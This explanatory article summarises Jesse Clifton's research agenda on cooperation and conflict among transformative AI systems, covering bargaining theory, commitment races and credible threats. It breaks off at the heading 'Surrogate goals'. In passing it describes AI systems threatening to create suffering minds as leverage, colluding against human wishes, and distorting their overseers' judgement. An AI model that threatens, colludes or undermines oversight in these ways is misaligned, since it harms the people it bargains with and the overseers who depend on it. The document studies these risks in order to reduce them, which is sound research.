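# Jesse Clifton's research agenda "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence"

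## What is the agenda, and why was it written?

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a research agenda on how to keep powerful AI systems, and the people who use them, out of destructive conflict. Much research on long-term AI safety is about how to make a system do what its operators want. Clifton asks what happens when several such systems have to bargain with each other. Even if each system serves its operators faithfully, they could still end up at war, as competent governments sometimes do. The agenda draws on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics, machine learning and the philosophy of decision-making. It consists mostly of open questions, with some small worked models that show what an answer might look like.

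"Transformative AI", or TAI, is the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify the AI's design, so it covers both a single system with goals of its own and what the engineer Eric Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, an array of narrow but powerful tools used by people. Although an AI must have goals to go rogue, two governments that rely on such tools could go to war without any AI having goals.

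Clifton wrote the agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a group that worked on reducing extreme suffering. It was first published as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, starting with the preface on 13 December 2019 and ending on 22 December. A single document followed in January 2020. On 6 March 2020 the organisation dropped the EAF brand, renamed its research institute and began calling itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In the post announcing this, CLR (2020) also said that it had hired Clifton as Research Director. The agenda posts now carry the new name. Clifton is the sole author, but colleagues supplied notes. Lukas Gloor contributed them for much of the section on strategy, and Anni Leskelä for its part on commitment and transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo, Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein also contributed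 notes. The agenda was written mainly for people in AI safety and strategy, and secondarily for academics in neighbouring fields. It was also meant to invite people to work on its questions.

### The motivation

The central concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is s-risks, which are risks of suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to the suffering expected in the future. In the agenda's preface, CLR wrote that such suffering might come about through malevolence, by accident or in the course of conflict. It considered the risks from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected, and left work on hatred and sadism to other projects.

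CLR thought that strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Suppose an AI system wants resources that belong to an agent who cares about the welfare of others. Threatening to create a great many suffering minds might sway that agent more than threatening to destroy it. The threatener need not enjoy cruelty or care about suffering at all, since it would use suffering only as leverage. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the result is suffering on whatever scale the technology allows. CLR's historical example is the Cold War, which shows that threats can endanger a whole civilisation. It is weaker evidence that anyone would aim such threats at altruists, and the preface doesn't estimate how likely that is.

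Clifton sees reasons to think AI may change the long-standing problems of conflict and bargaining. The losses from a failed bargain may grow with the power of the parties. Machines may also have abilities that people and states have only weakly. They may be able to make credible commitments (promises or threats that others have reason to believe), modify themselves or build successors, and model one another, for instance by reading each other's source code. Unlike a diplomat, a system with these abilities could rewrite itself so that it cannot back down, then let its counterpart inspect the result. This would not in itself favour peace, since the inspection would make a threat as believable as a promise to keep a treaty.

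The agenda covers, in order, AI strategy and governance, the credibility of commitments, peaceful ways of bargaining, current AI architectures, systems with humans in the loop, and the foundations of rational agency.

### Cooperation failure

The agenda aims to prevent what Clifton calls cooperation failures, in which interactions between AI-enabled actors waste value that all of them could have kept. War is the clearest example. Coercion also counts, because carrying out a threat hurts the target and takes effort from the threatener, who may also face retaliation or legal trouble. A reader of the sequence objected that societies rely on threats, such as those in criminal law. That is a fair objection to condemning all threats, but Clifton's point is about carrying them out, and a criminal law does most of its good when courts rarely have to punish anyone.

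Many cooperation failures have the form of a social dilemma, a game in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but individual players may have reason to defect. Clifton gives three classic examples. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

| What the players do | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects | −3, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 2 |
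| Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates | 0, −3 | 1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

The usual tool for analyzing such games is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does (0 rather than −1, or −2 rather than −3). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives both players −2, although mutual cooperation would give them −1. The standard application is the arms race, in which both states arm although both would prefer that neither did. In Stag Hunt, a player does best to cooperate if they expect cooperation (3 rather than 2) and to defect if they expect defection (1 rather than 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are thus both equilibria, and players fail to reach the better one only if they doubt that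 the other will cooperate.

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each of them one player drives on (defects) while the other swerves (cooperates). Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, but if both drive on, they crash and get −10 each. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise independently. If the other player defects with probability *q*, cooperating yields −*q* on average and defecting yields (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. A player will randomise only if the two are equal, which gives *q* = 0.1. So each defects a tenth of the time, and they crash in 1% of plays even though neither has made a mistake. The expected payoff is −0.1 each, all of it from the crashes, because the gains and losses from one-sided defection cancel out.

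If a crash is worth −100 instead of −10, each player defects only 1% of the time, crashes fall to one in 10,000, and the expected loss shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. In this equilibrium, the players become so much more careful that they lose less on average, even though each crash is worse. This is in tension with the idea that more powerful actors will lose more, but it holds only while the players are in this equilibrium. Two players who each count on the other to swerve will crash however bad the outcome, and Clifton lists this kind of uncoordinated choice between equilibria as a cause of crashes, alongside randomising.

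A reader pointed out that the payoffs in the Chicken table also fail the agenda's own definition of a social dilemma, which Clifton takes from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. In that definition, *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection, *T* from defecting against a cooperator and *S* from cooperating against a defector. A social dilemma requires *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and either greed (*T* − *R*) or fear (*P* − *S*) must be above zero. Chicken fails the third condition because 2*R* is 0 and *T* + *S* is 1 − 1, also 0. The single document has the same inequality and payoffs. Changing the third condition to 2*R* ≥ *T* + *S* would fix the mistake without affecting the analysis of crashes.

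Clifton relies little on these tables. Real disputants have private information, negotiate over long periods and watch one another, so the agenda also uses political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why rational states go to war. TAI systems won't necessarily behave like rational players either, and some may follow a messy mix of rules of thumb that no simple set of payoffs describes.

### Strategy and governance

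The damage from a cooperation failure will depend on who holds the technology at the time. Clifton provisionally accepts that a single dominant actor looks safest, since it would have no rivals left to fight, but this leaves out the struggle to become dominant. Scholars of international relations have also long disagreed about which distribution of power is safest. In 1964, Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued for many powers, and Kenneth Waltz argued for two. Clifton therefore asks which distributions carry the least risk, whether AI capabilities will jump (which would favour a single winner) or grow gradually, and which policies could concentrate or spread them without feeding an arms race.

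Clifton also asks what misaligned systems, those whose goals differ from their operators', would be like. The extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A near miss would have goals close to human ones but wrong in some respect. For someone worried about s-risks, the near miss may be more dangerous, because a system with almost human values might fill the world with minds and get their welfare wrong, whereas a paperclip maximiser has no particular reason to create minds that can suffer. The kinds of conflict to prepare for depend partly on which kind of system is more likely, and on whether aligned systems could cooperate with misaligned ones at all. Clifton also asks whether misaligned systems will be misaligned when they are deployed, or will start out aligned and fail to preserve their goals.

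AI could also shift the balance between offence and defence in military technology or computer security. According to one theory of international conflict, how likely war is and what form it takes depend on this balance. Clifton asks in particular whether the leading developers of TAI could defend themselves against cyberattack.

Clifton would look for evidence in history. Researchers could study nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets to measure what the people making threats lost and gained, who else was harmed, and what made some victims easier to threaten than others. The Treaty on Open Skies, under which states let one another fly over their territory to observe military activity, is a precedent for mutual inspection. Contract law is another case. The ability to sign enforceable contracts seems to have brought large gains from trade, but the law does not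 typically let a blackmailer commit to going to prison if he fails to carry out his threat. It is an open question how much of the benefit depends on that restriction, which would not bind AI systems that could commit to anything. Clifton admits that it is unclear how much we can learn about TAI from human cases. He expects them to be most useful where humans are still involved in the decisions.

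Clifton ends the section with the concern that the research itself could do harm. A better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common, and idealised models could be harmful if used naively, as critics have said of some formal work on Cold War strategy. Clifton calls the study of these dangers a critical research direction, but gives it only one paragraph and offers no rule for telling which results would be safer unpublished. This is a large gap because commitment is the agenda's main subject.

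### Does the work matter to people who do not prioritise s-risks?

The introduction to the single-document version makes its case without mentioning s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's preface does mention them, and readers commenting on it argued about whether the case for the agenda could be separated from s-risks. One reader found the concept hard to pin down. The preface had at first defined s-risks by suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". By that definition, a future in which humanity settles a great many planets, each much like Earth today, would count as an s-risk, though the reader was not sure it would even be unacceptable. EAF later switched to a relative definition, which considers both the amount of suffering in a future and how much to expect in other futures.

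The same reader asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to different technical work. Clifton answered that it changes research priorities within AI safety and draws more attention to some dangers, such as near misses. But he had tried to pick directions that are especially important for s-risks and also valuable to people who do not share that concern.

Rohin Shah, whose Alignment Newsletter summarised new research in the field, agreed that conflict and threats are the most plausible cause of s-risks, because an AI that is indifferent to people could do without them and would have no reason to make them suffer. He therefore thought the agenda should appeal to anyone who considers s-risks far more important than everything else. He thought other people would do more good with other safety research, since an indifferent AI seemed to him a more likely failure and easier to address with technical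 solutions. Flo, who wrote the newsletter's summary of the agenda, was more favourable and thought work on cooperation was useful under most value systems.

Shah qualified his opinion in replies to comments. One commenter noted that if a civilisation spanning galaxies spent even 0.01% of its resources on programs that suffer, the total suffering would far exceed any on Earth, even without conflict. Shah replied that he had meant only the largest s-risks, those with widespread optimisation for suffering. Another commenter pointed out that many safety proposals keep a human overseer, which makes the question of when humans believe an AI's commitments important on almost any moral view. Shah still would not recommend working on those parts of the agenda, but he rewrote his opinion, which had read as though the agenda were useless for anything but s-risks. He added that he could imagine it being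 quite important for strategy research.

The remaining disagreement is about priority. Clifton claimed that the work has value for other people, and Shah claimed that other work has more value, so both can be right. In March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk went further than Clifton in *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, calling more cooperative AI "robustly valuable for everybody" with an interest in shaping the long-run future. It pointed to two other agendas, *Cooperative AI* and *AI Research Considerations for Existential Safety*, that cover similar topics but were written for different reasons. The existence of these agendas is decent evidence for Clifton's claim but has little bearing on Shah's.

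Clifton has since come to doubt the agenda's motivation for a different reason. He became CLR's Executive Director and stepped down in January 2025. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's (2025) announcement, he explained that he had become increasingly convinced that we are "clueless about the sign" of efforts against s-risks, meaning that we cannot tell whether they lower or raise expected suffering. CLR's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not, and his successors kept the mission. Clifton moved to part-time roles at CLR and at the grantmaker Polaris Ventures, where he was to lead on animal welfare. CLR's *Team* page now lists him only as a trustee. His doubt weakens his reason for writing the agenda but does not affect its analysis of conflict. The doubt is a far more general form of the worry that research on commitment could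 backfire.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has meanwhile turned towards experiments. In its *2025 Plans*, CLR committed most of its research effort to work with language models and listed negotiation between models as a candidate topic. It chose instead to study the personas that models acquire in training, according to its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*. This model persona agenda covers how traits such as spitefulness and sadism emerge and spread beyond the training data, and CLR announced in its *Summer Update 2026* that it would narrow the work to malevolent personas. CLR's other agenda in 2026 concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Clifton's agenda still has the most influence on this second agenda, according to CLR's *Research Overview*.

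## Why would rational AI systems fight when a deal would leave both better off?

War destroys things that both sides want. Two rational states that foresee this should be able to agree on a settlement that gives each at least what it expects from fighting, and then share what the war would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what prevents such agreements. He thought most existing explanations didn't answer that question. The lack of a world government to stop states from using force doesn't explain why the two sides fail to agree beforehand on something better for both, and neither does a leader's expectation of gaining from a war. Clifton took his starting list of causes from Fearon's answers.

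Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do 0.1 of damage to each side. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. More generally, if A wins with probability *p* and war does damage *a* to A and *b* to B, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is the total damage from the war. More destructive weapons therefore leave more room for a deal, although they also make failing to reach one worse.

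Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. The sides must know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither side can prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a fair share. And the prize must be divisible.

### Private information

If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, it expects 0.7 from war and won't accept less in a deal. If B puts A's chance at 0.4, B expects 0.5 from war and will concede at most 0.5, so no split satisfies both.

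Fearon thinks these different estimates themselves need explaining. He assumes that rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate, so A and B must know different things, and both could gain by pooling what they know. But each also has reason to mislead the other. A state that exaggerates its strength may get better terms, and one that reveals its war plans may lose the advantage they gave it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its attack by explaining how it would work.

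War can also break out when both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1, and everyone knows that A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war and would suffer harm of 0.1 from fighting it. A thinks the harm to B is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If A demands 0.7, B will accept in either case. If A demands the whole prize, B will give in if its harm would be high and fight if it would be low. A gets 1 if B gives in and an average of 0.5 (0.6 minus 0.1) if B fights, for an overall average of 0.75. So A does better to demand everything, at a 50% risk of war. Asking B doesn't help, because B would claim that its harm would be low either way. In a more general version of this game, Fearon proved that A makes the same demand whatever B announces, provided that the announcement doesn't itself affect either side's payoff and A doesn't choose its demand at random.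 To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined B would be afraid to do, such as mobilising troops, and that can itself cause a war.

It is less clear how much of real war this explains. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an adversary's firmness as evidence that they themselves were less likely to win. He suspects that differences in reasoning about a complicated world may matter more than military secrets. Powell (2006) adds in *War as a Commitment Problem* that missing information is a poor explanation of long wars. The two sides in a civil war usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Britain also became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. If Powell is right, AI systems could still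 go to war even if they shared all their information.

### Commitment

Suppose there is a prize of 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war takes whatever prizes remain. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 later, and a war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. The rising side makes the offers. If the declining side fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 in the first period. In the second it will get only 0.2, since war would then be worth 0.3 − 0.1 to it and the rising side has no reason to offer more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2, so the declining side attacks.

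Both sides would have preferred a deal. War now gives the rising side only 0.5, whereas a promise to split both prizes 0.7 to 0.3 in favour of the declining side would give the declining side 1.4 and the rising side 0.6. But once the rising side has grown strong, it will want to break the promise, and nothing can force it to keep its word. This problem arises even though neither side has a secret or misjudges the other. As Fearon says, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by its rival.

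The outcome in this example depends on who makes the offers. If the declining side made them in the second period, it could get 0.4, because war would then be worth only 0.6 to its rival, and peace could bring it 1.4 in total. Powell showed that war occurs regardless of who makes the offers if the rising side's gain in what it can secure by force exceeds what peace would save. Here peace saves 0.2, but waiting a period raises the rising side's war payoff by only 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. If the declining side's chance of winning fell to 0.1 instead of 0.3, that payoff would rise to 0.8, a gain of 0.3, and no believable offer could prevent war. The danger comes from large, fast shifts in power, which is a reason for concern about AI if its capabilities can jump.

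Fearon describes two related cases. One is a first-strike advantage. If A is much more likely to win when it attacks first than when B does, and the difference exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting, at least one side will want to attack however they divide what is in dispute. He doubts that the advantage is often so large, but a smaller one still narrows the range of deals that will hold. The other is a concession that makes the side receiving it more powerful. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to Stalin, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

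### Indivisible stakes

Some things, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to share. Fearon accepted that this could in principle lead rational states to war, but he found it less compelling than the other explanations because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Sometimes states can't make such arrangements. For example, nobody proposed that two princes take turns as king of Spain. Fearon thought the obstacle in these cases was usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the thing in dispute.

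Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. War over an indivisible prize gives each side a chance of winning but harms both, so both would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds. Clifton adapts this into an example of simulated conflict. Suppose a territory is worth 10 to each of two countries, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 2 by fighting. War yields 4 and 2 on average. If both trust a war simulator that gives the same odds, they can run it once and give the territory to the winner, for averages of 6 and 4.

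The loser then has a reason to break the deal, because it is left with nothing and a real war would still be worth 4 to the first country or 2 to the second. The simulator also has to be right about the odds, and each side may be hiding information about them. So the example works only if the parties have already solved the problems of commitment and private information, and Clifton therefore treats these problems as the most plausible causes of war.

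One reader of the sequence questioned why credibility should rank above indivisibility, since the argument seemed to work equally well in reverse. The reader thought that parties who could disclose everything and divide the stakes would often not need commitments, because nobody has an incentive to break a settlement they prefer to war. Clifton replied that a state that expects to lose relative power may still attack, even with complete information and divisible stakes. The two-period example shows that he is right, since its prizes can be split in any proportion and neither side has secrets. Disclosure and divisibility therefore don't remove the commitment problem, whereas commitment and disclosure do make indivisibility harmless as long as the parties can randomise.

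### Incompatible commitments

In all of these explanations, each side responds sensibly to what the other will actually do. Wars might also start because the sides guess wrong about what the other will do. Fearon set such coordination failures aside, at least for Stag Hunt, where he thought two states could avoid them by talking. That is plausible when both want the same outcome. But in Chicken each driver wants the other to swerve, and talking doesn't settle who will.

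Each side in a standoff can be tempted to commit first. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other with no good choice but to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. Clifton, following Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this dynamic a commitment race. AI systems or their overseers might rush to commit to carrying out a threat unless they get their way, before they know what others have committed to. The parties then fight because they can bind themselves to threats, whereas the usual problem is that they can't bind themselves to a deal.

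Transparency could make conflict less likely or more likely. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice a doomsday device under construction and can object in time. But transparency also makes commitments more effective, since a driver in a game of chicken gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it. Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger. Timing seems to matter a good deal. Seeing a commitment early helps because its maker can still be talked out of it, but if others can see only the finished commitment, each side has a reason to commit first.

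Clifton developed the idea in a 2020 post on the equilibrium and prior selection problems, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) summarised the following year. Equilibrium selection concerns which agreements count as acceptable. One AI might insist on equal shares and another on shares in proportion to contribution, and each might punish anything else. Prior selection concerns the beliefs agents start with. If two agents start with different beliefs about each other's private information, one may dismiss the other's real threat as a bluff. Fearon rules this out by assuming that the same information leads to the same beliefs. CLR drops that assumption because many models of another agent may fit the same data, especially when that agent has reason to hide what it is like. As a partial remedy, CLR proposed that agents first agree on an explicit model of their situation, including the starting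 probabilities, though they could still make incompatible commitments about how to divide the gains.

The same Center on Long-Term Risk update lists five causes of conflict:

- uncertainty about the other side's resolve or strength, with a reason to misrepresent one's own
- inability to commit credibly to an agreement
- mistaken observations, which lead agents to punish defections that never happened
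- incompatible commitments
- no wish to find a deal, or a positive wish to do harm

The list of causes of conflict no longer includes indivisible stakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates mistaken observations with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who faced a false warning of a nuclear launch. Only the last cause on the list would be a failure of alignment.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a much broader report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, covers much of the same ground. Its seven risk factors include information asymmetries and commitment problems, as well as network effects and selection pressures. It also treats collusion, in which AI systems cooperate when people don't want them to, as a separate failure. That problem would get worse if AI systems became better at cooperating.

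### Would capable AI systems avoid conflict unaided?

In 2022, Clifton wrote three posts with Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni that address the objection that an AI clever enough to start a catastrophic war should also be clever enough to see that a deal would be better and to find a way to make it stick. The posts discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities or better. The introduction, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Center on Long-Term Risk), says such work is worthwhile only if AGIs won't always avoid costly conflict by themselves, and if ordinary alignment work is either not enough to prevent it or not necessary for reducing it.

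In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton concedes much of the objection. AGIs might copy themselves and let others inspect the copies, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. If the parties have complete information and can make conditional commitments and randomise jointly, an efficient equilibrium is always available. One can still be available when they have private information, if they can also disclose it conditionally. An agent could offer to reveal its strength and its secret weapons if the other first commits to a lottery that reflects each side's true odds of winning, and to making no harmful use of what it learns. Japan could have used such an arrangement before its 1904 war with Russia. In other cases no such offer is needed, because strong parties that can prove their strength will do so, and everyone else will take silence as a sign of weakness.

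Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might still fail to solve the problems of information and commitment:

- **Competition:** Making a successor that others can inspect may take time, and an agent that stops to do it may fall fatally behind.
- **Timing:** AI systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can redesign themselves or understand one another's workings.
- **Computation:** The only way to find out how willing a complex civilisation is to fight may be to run expensive simulations of it, and it may be impossible to check that it has revealed everything.

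Conflict between AIs and humans could be even harder to avoid, since people can't offer their source code for inspection. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to this case and argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely. AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and AIs and humans analyse information differently. Fearon would have classed the last of these as bounded rationality and left it off his list.

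Even parties with perfect powers of commitment and disclosure could make incompatible commitments. They may fail to reach an efficient equilibrium even if one exists, and they may have to commit before they know what others will commit to. Clifton suggests layered commitments, in which parties whose demands clash try a second bargaining procedure before they fight, and a third if that also fails. This should help, but only if the parties' procedures are compatible at some layer.

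An AI's preferences could also make conflict more likely. A spiteful agent counts its rival's losses as partly a gain, so war seems less bad to it and it prefers fewer deals to fighting. An agent that likes risk will also fight more readily. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful that it would reject every deal, but milder spite would worsen every other cause of conflict. Training could produce spite by rewarding agents for beating their opponents instead of for doing well in absolute terms.

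Partial progress in commitment and disclosure may even backfire. If threats become somewhat more credible, agents may make more of them, and the total damage could rise before perfect credibility would reduce it. Clifton acknowledges this risk, which makes improving commitment and disclosure an uncertain recommendation while AI systems are only moderately good at either.

These arguments refute the claim that intelligence guarantees peace, but they do not show how often intelligent agents would fail to avoid conflict. The taxonomy behind them assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and the argument that the taxonomy is complete is informal. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that current disagreements are about how likely and how large such conflicts would be and which interventions work, not about whether they are possible.

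#### When is intent alignment enough?

An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its overseers want. One question in the 2022 posts is whether such AIs could still get into an unendorsed conflict, one that results from decisions none of the humans behind them would approve after proper reflection. This excludes wars that people knowingly order and would still endorse. For intent-aligned AIs to get into an unendorsed conflict, they must either be bad at cooperating or misunderstand what their overseers want from a negotiation, and consultation with the overseers must fail to catch the problem.

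Intent alignment is therefore enough if the AIs consult their overseers in time and the overseers answer sensibly. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several ways this could fail. Developers could lock in a design that can't solve the commitment problem. The AIs could unintentionally distort their overseers' judgement. A disaster could leave the overseers unable to correct an AI that has misunderstood them. If alignment fails altogether, developers might still have kept spite out of a system by changing its early training, even without knowing what other goals it would develop.

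#### Can the work wait?

In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk gave five reasons not to leave all research on preventing AI conflict to aligned AI assistants. Alignment may fail before such assistants exist. Early aligned systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, and bad habits could become permanent. Developers may jump straight to very capable systems with no helpful intermediate stage. Events may then move too fast for careful thought. Finally, knowing how far cooperation failures can be prevented would inform strategy today.

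The point about successors is the most persuasive, because a wiser system can't later undo a binding commitment made early. But it supports a narrower programme than the one Clifton set out in 2020. According to the 2022 posts, researchers should put aside questions that assistants could answer in time and concentrate on how to use those assistants safely. One suggestion is a manual for the overseers of early AGIs, with advice on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or forbid.

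## How could AI systems make believable commitments and bargain without fighting?

Suppose a threatener demands a resource from a target. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses, the threatener chooses whether to carry out the threat, which would make the target lose 10 and the threatener lose 2. By then the threatener has nothing to gain from carrying it out. A target that foresees this will refuse, and a threatener that foresees the refusal won't make the threat.

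This is the reasoning behind subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to be a Nash equilibrium both in the whole game and in what remains of it at each point. Suppose one player plans to carry out a threat if refused, and the other plans to give in. These strategies are a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, since neither player gains by deviating alone, but they aren't subgame perfect, because after a refusal the threatener would do better not to carry out the threat.

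Clifton describes three ways in which a threat can become credible anyway. First, a threatener that will face more targets can build a reputation by following through. Second, some agents carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair offers. AI systems might behave similarly if they have humans in the loop or picked up such habits from training alongside other agents. Third, the threatener can use a commitment device, which removes the option of backing down or penalizes it. In this example, any penalty above 2 would be enough. Such a device could also make a promise to keep the peace believable.

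### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's code matches its own and defects otherwise. With the agenda's payoffs, two players who both submit it get −1 each. If one of them submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the deviator gets −3 by cooperating or −2 by defecting. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

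The program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it would reject a program that behaves identically but has one extra blank line. Developers working independently would have to agree on the exact text first. The players must also trust that the code controls what happens. Clifton imagines two robots that make their moves by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can check that the program's output is what moves the other's finger. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a fact without revealing anything else, might help with this problem. The agenda leaves open how agents could cooperate with only partial access to each other's code, and when they would agree to reveal their code at all.

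### What else could make a commitment believable?

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the mechanisms that AI systems might use to make commitments and finds serious drawbacks in all of them. Source code is informative only if someone can understand it, and systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as brains are. Later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, but there would first be a period when AI was very capable but bad at making commitments. Even a perfectly readable agent could have tampered with something in its surroundings before it was inspected.

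Several agents could instead build an arbitrator together, a system with no goals of its own that judges whether each of them means what it says. It would have to be much larger than the agents, perhaps enormously so. Humans have far larger brains than the nematode *C. elegans*, yet after years of effort they still don't understand most of what its 302 neurons do. Building the arbitrator could therefore take more resources than the deals it makes possible are worth. A network of trust would take fewer. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have a long history, A and C can deal through B, though this depends on which agents happen to trust each other.

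Simple automatic devices are easier to verify. The Soviet Union presumably built one to guarantee nuclear retaliation, though it told outsiders little about it, which limited its value as a deterrent. Such devices can't represent a complicated contract, and they may go off by mistake. An agent can also delegate to a representative with different incentives, but then it must convince others that the representative really has those incentives. Repeated dealings help least when the stakes are highest, because an agent that plans to cheat only then has good reason to be honest beforehand.

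One reason for optimism, according to Leskelä, is that promises may be easier to make credible than threats. Many of these mechanisms need the other party's cooperation, and the target of a threat does not want to help verify it. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they are better suited to destruction than to trade.

### When does a peaceful settlement exist?

Credible commitments don't remove the problem of private information. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay asked what any bargaining procedure could achieve if each side remains free to reject a settlement and fight. Clifton uses their result for the case where each side knows what war would cost but not how strong the other is. A settlement that always avoids war then exists only if war is costly enough, because each side, even when it is as strong as it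 could be, must get at least as much from the settlement as it would expect from fighting.

Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8, and equally strong sides have even odds. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects to win with probability 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5. If the prize is worth 1 and war costs each side *c*, a strong side expects 0.65 − *c* from war, so it will accept half the prize only if *c* is at least 0.15. If *c* is lower, no other bargaining procedure can guarantee peace either. Because a weak side can pretend to be strong, the procedure would have to give each side at least 0.65 − *c*, and two such shares add up to more than 1.

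Fey and Ramsay found that uncertainty about costs does much less harm. For example, if both sides know they are evenly matched, each does better with an even split than with war, whatever war would cost.

The calculation also assumes that the two sides start from the same probabilities. Suppose A is strong and would lose the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize by going to war. If A thinks B is weak with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, it expects to win with probability 0.77 and wants at least 0.62 of the prize. B, still assuming even chances, believes that half should satisfy any opponent. Clifton suggests that a trusted third party could estimate the probabilities from public data, but the sides would then have to agree on whom to trust. He worries that each attempt to settle such a question could start another round of bargaining.

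The Center on Long-Term Risk later proposed a partial remedy called collaborative game specification, in which A and B would agree on a shared model and could then apply a formal rule to it to choose an outcome. The method would help if they both wanted an accurate model, but it doesn't stop an agent from arguing for the model that favours it.

### Careful commitments

Clifton also looks for an alternative to the commitment race. Suppose two agents want a prize worth 1, and each can commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up the prize. If only one commits, it takes the whole prize. If both commit, they carry out their threats and get −9 each, and if neither commits, they split the prize equally. In this game of Chicken, if the other agent commits with probability *q*, committing yields 1 − 10*q* on average and not committing yields (1 − *q*)/2. These are equal when *q* is 1/19,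 so in the mixed equilibrium each agent commits one time in 19 and gets 9/19 on average.

In Clifton's more careful version of the commitment, an agent carries out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular split. Any split that gives the first agent between 9/19 and 10/19 leaves both with more than they expected from the original game. If both commit to the same split, neither carries out a threat.

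The agents may find it hard to choose the same split. An even split is the obvious choice here because their positions are identical, but in most disputes the two sides' positions differ. One agent might use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which keeps their gains in proportion to the most that each could have got. They could then commit to different splits and carry out their threats over a small disagreement about fairness. The same could happen if their estimates of the payoffs differed slightly. Clifton suggests committing to a procedure instead, such as a series of alternating offers, which gives the agents more than one chance to agree.

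Each agent must also expect only 9/19 from the original game. An agent that is sure its rival will back down expects the whole prize, so it will reject every split.

### Surrogate goals

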